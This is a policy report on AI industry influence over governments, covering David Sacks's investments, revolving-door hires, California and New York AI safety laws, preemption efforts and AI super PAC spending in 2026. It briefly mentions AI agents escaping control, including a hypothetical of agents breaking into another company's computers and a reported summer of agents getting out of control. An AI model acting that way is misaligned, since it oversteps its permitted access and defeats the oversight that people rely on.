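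SpaceX warned investors that foreign governments and commercial customers might stay away if they saw the company as too close to the American government or armed forces (Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026)). If enough of them did, the American government's closeness to SpaceX would have damaged one of its own sources of power abroad.

### What Europe has managed to replace

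European governments have had the most success replacing office software. Besides the ICC, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source programs in October 2025. In January 2026 France told its ministries to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video-calling service by 2027. Anyone can copy and adapt open-source software, so a determined administration can switch within a year or two. Both examples cover only a small part of the European public sector.

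Synergy estimated in mid-2025 that European companies held about 15% of Europe's cloud market, roughly half their share in 2017, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70%. European providers grew during those years, but the American companies grew much faster and spent far more on data centres.

Satellites will take even longer to replace. The investor newsletter longyield counted about 10,300 Starlink satellites in orbit at the end of March 2026. The European Union's planned network, IRIS², will have about 290 and is due to be fully working around 2030. IRIS² is mainly meant to carry the most sensitive government messages, which a smaller network could do, but it could not replace Starlink for an army the size of Ukraine's.

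Europe has a partial substitute for American AI in Mistral, a French developer that signed an agreement with France's armed forces ministry in January 2026. Its models are weaker than the best American ones, and it trains them on American chips. Governments can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no supplier or foreign government can switch it off. That model would be some months behind the best, which is acceptable for most office work but perhaps not for defending a network against attackers who have the best model.

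Finnish researchers interviewed in Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026) thought the sanctions on the ICC could be the turning point that makes Europe reduce its technological dependence. This may be optimistic, since earlier shocks led to more talk than migration. Software is also only part of the problem. By November the court had left Microsoft, but the Netherlands had only weeks to find a way to keep the court's international payments flowing, which the Dutch foreign minister called "challenging" (The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026)). The European Union could forbid European companies, including banks, to comply with the sanctions, but the minister had described that law as the "nuclear option", since a bank that obeyed it might lose access to the dollar.

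## People who move between AI companies and government

David Sacks advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026 while remaining a partner in Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. An industry with such an adviser in the White House has less need to make threats like Elon Musk's over Dragon. It is hard to tell whether Sacks served the industry or simply agreed with it, and the same is true of many people who move between AI companies and governments.

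### David Sacks's investments and waivers

The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) counted 708 technology investments in Sacks's financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The filings understated these ties by listing 438 of the investments as software or hardware companies, although the firms promoted themselves as AI businesses. The count doesn't show what the stakes were worth, and many may have been small.

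US law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, unless the government waives the rule. Sacks received a waiver for crypto in March 2025. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), he and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, of which at least $85 million was his own. The White House reasoned that his remaining stakes in private crypto companies were too small to affect his work because they made up less than 3.8% of his investments, though for a billionaire that could still be tens of millions of dollars. In June, Axios (2025) reported that, according to another White House memorandum, he was also selling his holdings in large AI companies such as xAI and Meta.

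Kathleen Clark, a law professor who studies government ethics, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance. Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold promising investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers, but the crypto waiver describes the final decision as the White House's own. An official can also lose money by taking a job and still own companies that his policies make more valuable.

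Sacks could keep working for Craft because he was a special government employee, a temporary status with looser ethics rules and a limit of 130 days' service in any 365. In a September 2025 letter, eight members of Congress asked how many days he had worked, since the administration had by then reached its 167th business day (Senator Warren's office, 2025). Craft had said that Sacks split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House said it counted only the days he did government work, but outsiders could not check the count.

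The post gave him a say over decisions worth a great deal to the industry. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the advocacy group Revolving Door Project, reports that he co-wrote the administration's AI Action Plan and negotiated a deal for the United Arab Emirates to buy 500,000 American AI chips. He also helped reopen chip sales to China. The New York Times estimated that policies he had pushed could bring Nvidia and similar companies up to $200 billion in new sales, and reported that his advice had sometimes gone against national security recommendations. These policies suited chip makers better than they suited some AI developers. Anthropic, for example, had publicly opposed selling advanced chips to China.

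Sacks stepped down in March 2026, saying his time as a special government employee had ended, according to Reuters. He became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, whose members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (The Daily Signal). The Revolving Door Project counts twelve of the council's thirteen members as industry executives or venture capitalists. The council can only make recommendations, but its members have other ways of reaching the president.

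### The order that came back shorter

By May, officials had spent weeks negotiating the order on voluntary review of new models. The draft then allowed up to 90 days for a review. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic favoured the plan. Sacks attended official briefings on it and reportedly indicated that he would not block it. The White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to watch Trump sign the order on the afternoon of 21 May.

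Between the night before the ceremony and that morning, Trump spoke to Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk and Zuckerberg both ran companies building advanced models. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already on planes to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, quote an official who said that Sacks had called the president "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary review would become licensing in practice and slow American companies, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

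Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the president "just hates regulation", so the callers may have been persuading someone who already agreed with them.

The order's supporters, including White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, soon revived it, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration it could not put off an order forever. Sacks joined a White House meeting by phone on 1 June, and Trump gave his approval that night. Trump signed the order the next day without a ceremony, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). The signed order had a review window of 30 days, down from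 90.

Accounts differ on who shortened the 90-day period. A single unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks, and says he kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory. WIRED's sources say that AI companies, too, had complained about the 90 days. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* relays a CNN report that some companies in the talks had asked for 14 days. The Axios source also says that Sacks and a White House economic adviser, Ryan Baasch, pushed for the clause that rules out compulsory licensing. But Frazier and Rozenshtein found that clause in the leaked May draft, so the calls on 21 May cannot have produced it.

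Sacks called the shorter window "a game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. In the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, who had joined the firm after serving as Vice President Vance's counsel, described the change as a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document.

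### Whether the shorter order is evidence of capture

The episode has most of the features of a capture story, including rich investors, private phone calls and a rule that came back weaker. Carpenter and Moss would first ask what the public interest required. A longer review gives testers more time to find dangerous abilities, and CAISI has few staff to do the testing. But a longer review also delays access for people who could use improved models to defend their networks. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models within three months, so 90-day reviews would have overlapped. Without evidence on how long a thorough cyber test takes, critics cannot show that the public interest required a 90-day review rather than a 30-day one.

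Opinion polls do not settle this either. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release, but those voters could have accepted either version of the order.

The shift towards the industry is easier to establish. The final window was much closer to the 14 days that some companies wanted than to the 90 in the draft. But the companies disagreed. OpenAI and Anthropic, which led the field, were prepared to accept review, while two of the callers owned companies that were trying to catch up. A follower of Stigler could argue either that the leaders favoured a process their rivals would find harder, or that the rivals stopped a rule that might have slowed them down. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that technology companies have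 seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, which slightly favours the second explanation.

Intent and cause are even harder to establish. Sacks has long held that regulation would help China win the race to advanced AI. If he believed he was serving the public, his call might not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard. His influence is also uncertain, since Trump disliked the order anyway and companies were complaining about it through ordinary channels. There is fairly good evidence that the calls delayed the order by twelve days, but the claim that Sacks personally cut the window by two months rests on one unnamed source.

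Even if he did, his old job may not have been the reason. Zuckerberg also reached the president that morning, and he had never worked in the White House. This kind of access can come from money, friendship or past support, and rules about changing jobs wouldn't restrict it.

Both sides compromised, and nobody threatened to withhold anything. Bessent and Wiles got early access to new models, and the industry got the access period shortened. The 30-day window was still in the framework that officials finished in August. But Sacks's larger fear came true within weeks, when officials restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks defended the action against Anthropic, which does not fit the idea that he was simply the industry's agent.

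The government may also get more than 30 days by other means. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that agencies can make review a condition of federal contracts without a licensing law. An agency might first give bidders extra credit for taking part in review and later refuse bids from companies that do not. The people who stopped the signing ceremony would have difficulty opposing review requirements in thousands of separate contracts.

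### Former ministers and part-time officers

Most moves between AI companies and governments are less dramatic. As Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak hosted the first global summit on AI safety in 2023 and set up the body that became the AI Security Institute. In October 2025, fifteen months after leaving office, he became a senior adviser to Microsoft and to Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. Sunak could explain to Anthropic how ministers think and whom they trust, though he agreed not to advise on British policy or to lobby the government for two years after leaving office. He said he would give his pay to charity.

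George Osborne, who ran Britain's finance ministry until 2016, joined OpenAI at the end of 2025 to lead its work with national governments, a programme that helps countries build data centres and adopt OpenAI's products. He had been out of office for more than nine years, so he had few official secrets left to share. He was presumably valuable to OpenAI because finance ministers would take his calls. Like Cédric O, the former French minister who joined Mistral, he can influence governments without holding office.

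General Paul Nakasone retired as head of the US National Security Agency in February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. The agency had no special role in reviewing AI models at the time, and Nakasone has no say in the decisions its director now makes about them. But he knows how the agency judges threats, which could help OpenAI make its models safer or dispute the agency's findings.

Executives have also taken government roles without leaving their companies. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's research chief. They were to serve about 120 hours a year, advising on how the Army uses technology and recruits technical staff. The Army said they would stay out of decisions that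 could benefit their employers.

Three days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. The reservists probably had little to do with the contract, though the timing looked bad. A month later Anthropic, which had nobody in the unit, received an agreement of the same size. Officers' advice about what the Army needs is harder to police than their involvement in choosing contractors. An officer could stay out of every contract decision and still persuade generals that they need more of what his industry sells.

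### What interviews, news reports and public comments can show

Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry might capture American regulation. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials worry about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, ten mentioned the industry's influence on academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control over information. Seven mentioned officials deferring to people with high status in the industry, and seven mentioned influence through the media.

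Movement between AI companies and government was not among the six channels the experts mentioned most, although a former executive in government could contribute to several of them. The counts show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how much each one matters. The interviews also took place before Trump's second term, and experts might answer differently after seeing Sacks work in government.

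Birhane and colleagues (2026) used news coverage instead of interviews, coding 100 articles and identifying 27 patterns of influence. This method can show a wide range of tactics, with a public example of each. But it is a poor guide to how common each pattern is in government, because reporters write about conflicts they can discover and readers will care about. A leaked phone call is much more likely to appear in the news than a successful private conversation.

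Some scholars fear that companies capture regulators by burying them in technical material that only companies can produce. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that public comments alone let the industry do this. The study used an AI model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 possible AI regulations and government requests for information from ten federal agencies. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies supplied more research and legal sources.

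Tran and colleagues measured what evidence people sent, but did not test whether officials changed a rule because of it. They also left out 10,452 short comments, four-fifths of them from individuals, and any request the government never responded to. They cite earlier work by Love, who found that when agencies referred to a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. A company whose chief executive can call the president may not need to write a well-sourced comment.

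All three studies can identify possible routes of influence, but to show that influence changed a decision, researchers need something to compare that decision with. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) could make such comparisons in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* because American patent examiners each make many similar decisions. They found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other firms where they might have hoped to work.

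AI policy has had too few comparable decisions for such a test, but this could change. CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, according to Tillipman. If researchers had enough assessments and access to the results, they could check whether testers were gentler on companies that later hired them.

### Why governments hire from the industry

Most people who understand frontier models learned about them at AI companies. If governments refused to hire anyone with industry experience, they would have to rely even more on what companies told them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise ask those who have it, and how the companies that supply it have interests of their own. An official who used to work at a developer may be better at spotting flaws in its claims.

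Some of the best-qualified government testers came from AI companies. Paul Christiano, who had worked on model safety at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Jade Leung, who had also worked at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the British institute. The two offices probably could not have built serious tests without people like them.

The argument is weaker for Sacks. He knew the technology business well, but hiring an investor does not help a government that lacks people who can test models. He could also have advised Trump without setting policy. Still, the people who took over show what the government loses without industry insiders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that influence was passing to Bessent, Wiles and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, none of whom had worked at an AI developer. A senior cyber adviser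 was also leaving, which further reduced the administration's technical expertise.

The prospect of a company job does not always make officials lenient. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Those who later left to defend clients against the commission had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness showed their skill to future employers. Patent examiners could please a prospective employer more easily, by approving its application. AI testers could face either incentive. Finding a dangerous flaw impresses developers, but recommending a launch delay may annoy the developer that was about to offer the tester a job.

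### Cooling-off periods and recusal

The usual safeguard for people entering government is recusal, or staying out of decisions that affect their own interests. It works best when those interests are narrow. For example, a tester who used to work at Anthropic can test Google's models instead. Sacks could not have recused himself from everything that affected 449 companies with ties to AI and still done his job, so the White House relied on waivers. The alternative was to sell the investments before starting, but stakes in private companies are hard to sell quickly. Selling should become easier for people leaving Anthropic now that the public can buy its shares.

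People leaving government face cooling-off periods, which bar them for a time from lobbying their former colleagues. There is good evidence that these connections are worth money. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal et al., 2012) found that the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator fell by about 24% when that senator left office, although they knew just as much about policy as before. Clients had apparently been paying for the connection. A cooling-off period can reduce the connection's value, because former colleagues leave or are voted out in the meantime.

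Cooling-off rules may also make it harder for agencies to hire and keep experts. Law and Long (2011) compared American states that restricted the later careers of utility regulators with states that did not. Officials in the restricted states were less likely to go on to private jobs, as the laws intended, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. The states may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a long ban on working for developers could deter the people needed by AI testing offices, which already struggle to recruit.

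The British committee that advised on Sunak's new jobs could set conditions but could not punish anyone who ignored them. The government closed it that same month and gave its work to other bodies. Former ministers who break the rules may now have to return their severance pay, but this is unlikely to deter anyone earning a large salary from a technology company.

None of these safeguards would clearly have stopped the calls of 21 May. American cooling-off rules mainly restrict former officials who contact the government on someone else's behalf. Sacks was still co-chairing a government council, and there is no public evidence that he was calling for a client. Musk and Zuckerberg were speaking as company owners, which is legal. American lobbying law does not require executives to register for an occasional call to the president, and the public learned of these calls from leaks. Requiring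 the White House to publish such contacts would at least let voters and rival companies respond to them.

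## The campaign against American state AI laws and the 2026 elections

A phone call to the president can delay an executive order, but state laws come from fifty legislatures, so AI companies that object to them have lobbied governors and legislators one state at a time. Many have also asked for preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Since 2025, some of their executives and investors have also spent heavily on congressional elections.

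### California's two safety bills

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties, and required them to get an independent audit every year from 2026. According to the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would also have had to write a safety plan before training a model and be able to shut the model down.

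*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that the bill could have become a national standard in practice and that the technology industry lobbied intensely to defeat it. The companies disagreed, however. *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (Axios, 2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters.

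Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not want to leave the matter to Washington. He gave the presence of 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in the state as a reason to take regulation seriously, though it could also make a governor afraid of driving them away.

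A year later to the day, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Safety plan | Required before training | Required and published, but the company sets its own standards |
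| Oversight | A new Board of Frontier Models | The state's emergency services office receives reports |

Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, and its fullest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His criticism therefore does not explain why SB 53 dropped most of the duties that companies had fought. But he had also asked for rules based on evidence, and SB 53 was meant to carry out the recommendations of an expert group he convened after the veto, so lobbying was not the only influence on the bill.

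The industry won several concessions before SB 53 reached the governor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that the law fully covers. Legislators also let developers withhold from the public their risk assessments of models used only inside the company, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

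Legislators also narrowed which incidents a company must report. In the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If AI agents escaped and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident would not count under this provision.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, this is good evidence that the industry shifted a law in its own favour, but it doesn't show whether the public needed the provisions that legislators cut. The companies did not get everything they wanted. Large developers must now publish and follow a safety plan, which had been voluntary, and about every three months they must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed even the narrowed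 bill, and others wanted further changes. Anthropic supported the bill but would have preferred consistent federal rules, as Shen and Lim note in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

### How New York's bill came to resemble California's

New York's legislature passed its own safety bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) wrote that SB 53 mirrored it, but the version passed in June was stricter than SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 had, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

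Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble SB 53. They dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept some stricter terms. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The law takes effect in January 2027.

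Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Similar state laws are cheaper for a company to follow than fifty different ones. When New York copied California's approach, it also copied many of the concessions the industry had won there, so lobbying in California also helped companies in New York.

### Attempts to override the states

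In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors objected. Senators tried tying the moratorium to federal broadband money and then negotiated a five-year version, but that deal collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even the moratorium's leading advocate, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once the deal had failed. Still, the companies that wanted the moratorium could not make senators keep it. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December.

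President Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A president can sue a state or withhold certain funds, but cannot cancel a state law by order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this argument at each step. The order did not deter Hochul, who signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

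The administration had more effect in Colorado, which had passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as jobs and loans. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued to block it. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people when such a system is used. EPIC complained that the new law removes many of the safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, since Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it and legislators had already delayed it once. Even so, companies got most of what they wanted in Colorado before any court had ruled.

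In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal rules could implicitly override state laws like Colorado's first AI law. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. By late November neither this theory nor the task force had led to a court ruling.

Proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws became narrower during 2026. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It covered laws on AI development and would also have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

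The two sponsors returned in July with the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal mainly with those areas, so the bill still threatened both laws. On 19 November Trahan published a revised version with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but states could keep more protective ones. In eighteen months, the main proposal before Congress had gone from a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a federal minimum that states could exceed. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed neither, and the California and New York laws still stood.

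### Where the money came from

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

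Election donations are much larger. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 elections. Some of the money went to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The rest went to groups that do not have to name their donors. The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, argues that companies that spend money on politics tend to get the policies they want.

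The $180 million backed different policies. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. The rival network, Public First, has substantial backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Each network has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats.

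Both sides of the fight over AI regulation have money, although the side that wants less regulation started with more. Public First's budget contradicts an AI safety advocate's claim to POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. Not all donations are spent on elections. Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that the money is not used for elections, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, less than half of what donors gave.

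Leading the Future has also hidden some of what it paid for. The Intercept found that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

### The race against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026 in a safely Democratic Manhattan district, where the real contest was the June primary. The two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him by Sledge's count, or 42% of their primary spending nationwide.

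Bores, who had written an AI law, lost to Micah Lasher even though more AI money was spent for him than against him. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million in his favour, while Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him. These figures make it harder to read his defeat as the industry's punishment for the law. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally. Bores said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

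After that primary, the AI networks became more cautious. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

### What happened in November

Journalists often count AI and cryptocurrency money together, which makes the AI industry's losses look far bigger than they were. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by the two industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side, but over $64 million of that was crypto money spent on Ohio's Senate race.

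AI groups backed the loser in six of those nine races. By White's figures, they spent about $7.1 million on the six, including nearly $4.1 million in South Carolina, where Republican Darline Graham lost a Senate race. Stan puts the spending on Graham at $4.8 million and attributes it to Leading the Future's network. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline". Alliance for a Better Future, which White describes as conservative, backed losing Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas. Public First spent $960,000 in a primary backing an Alabama Republican who lost in November.

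Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation. But Fortune found that in the closest races, most Republicans supported by either AI network lost. Democrats won control of Congress that year, so many of these Republicans would probably have lost even without any AI money in their races. Voters were also angry about AI data centres, a more local issue than safety laws, and rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with shaping key races.

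Public First backed the winning side in two competitive races. In Nebraska it spent $263,000 supporting Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator who kept his seat, in the primary. In Colorado it spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman who lost to Democrat Manny Rutinel. Rutinel's win was a victory for the part of the industry that wants more regulation, so a single tally of wins for "AI money" would count a defeat for Leading the Future's position as a success.

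Win rates can hide losses in competitive races. Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC and the model for the AI ones, reported that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, or 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White counts 74 wins in the 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was already the favourite, and 10 wins in 18 competitive races. If Fairshake had backed the same 74 favourites and picked candidates in the other 18 races by coin toss, it would have won about 83 of 92 races on average, or 90%. Its overall win rate is therefore almost no evidence of its influence on voters.

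Leading the Future's preference for safe seats would inflate its win rate in the same way. The money may still have been well spent if the aim was to earn the winners' gratitude, because a member with a safe seat may vote on AI bills for decades and will probably take a donor's call.

### Whether legislators were afraid

Super PACs may not need to win elections to influence laws. White argues that much of the crypto industry's leverage in Congress comes from legislators' fear of its spending. The same could be true of the AI industry. Even if Bores lost for other reasons, a legislator elsewhere might conclude that writing an AI law means facing an $8 million campaign.

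If that fear was strong, legislators should have avoided tough AI bills before the election and become bolder after the super PACs lost. The first prediction was mostly wrong. House Democrats rejected the three-year freeze in June, while Leading the Future was spending heavily against Bores. By mid-September, one senator was preparing an AI "kill switch" bill, another wanted to ban superintelligence and a third had a safety bill (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senators from both parties were also expected to introduce a safety bill that month (Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

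None of those Senate bills was advancing, though. In the House, eleven AI bills had passed committee over the summer without reaching a vote of the full chamber (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The delay is weak evidence that party leaders were protecting members from a vote that would attract campaign spending against them, because Congress passes few bills on any subject shortly before an election.

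Legislators became bolder after the vote. Within a month Trahan had dropped her attempt to override stronger state laws, and other members had published two tougher bills. The timing fits the idea that legislators feared the super PACs less, but Democrats had also just won Congress, and a summer of incidents in which AI agents got out of control had already changed the debate. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined consumer and family groups in urging senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones (ARI 2026). One of the bolder legislators, Senator Adam Schiff, does not face voters again until 2030, so he had little reason to fear the super PACs even before the vote.

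A better test would compare votes on the same bill by legislators who were more and less exposed to hostile spending. The Senate's 99–1 vote can't be used for this, because the first big AI super PAC launched the following month. For now, there is more evidence that AI money changed candidates' campaigns than that it changed how legislators voted. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. That could change by the 2028 elections, when Transformer expects AI spending to far exceed the 2026 total.

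### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Three bills on frontier AI were under discussion in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none would override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

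Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding bill and sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would turn the informal approvals of June 2026 into a statutory licensing system. Both bills rely on independent organisations to check models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally and before release. Rules that apply only to sales don't cover internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities, or require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban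 on fully automated AI research.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with support from both parties, though it has just one Republican backer. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. Obernolte, Trahan's original partner, is still talking to her but has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act. Democrats will control Congress from January, but to enact any of the bills they would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

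The White House SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Companies had avoided such audits in California only fifteen months earlier, when legislators removed them from SB 53, so their victory may be short. However, a White House deadline is easier to withdraw than a law.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Anthropic had backed SB 53 and helped fund the network that wants stronger safeguards, so the draft surprised people who had considered the company an ally. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act.

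The draft required outside evaluators to assess developers' models, but it set no standards for evaluators and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court that the model was dangerous, and the court could not defer to the department's judgement. The court would also have had to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving it available.

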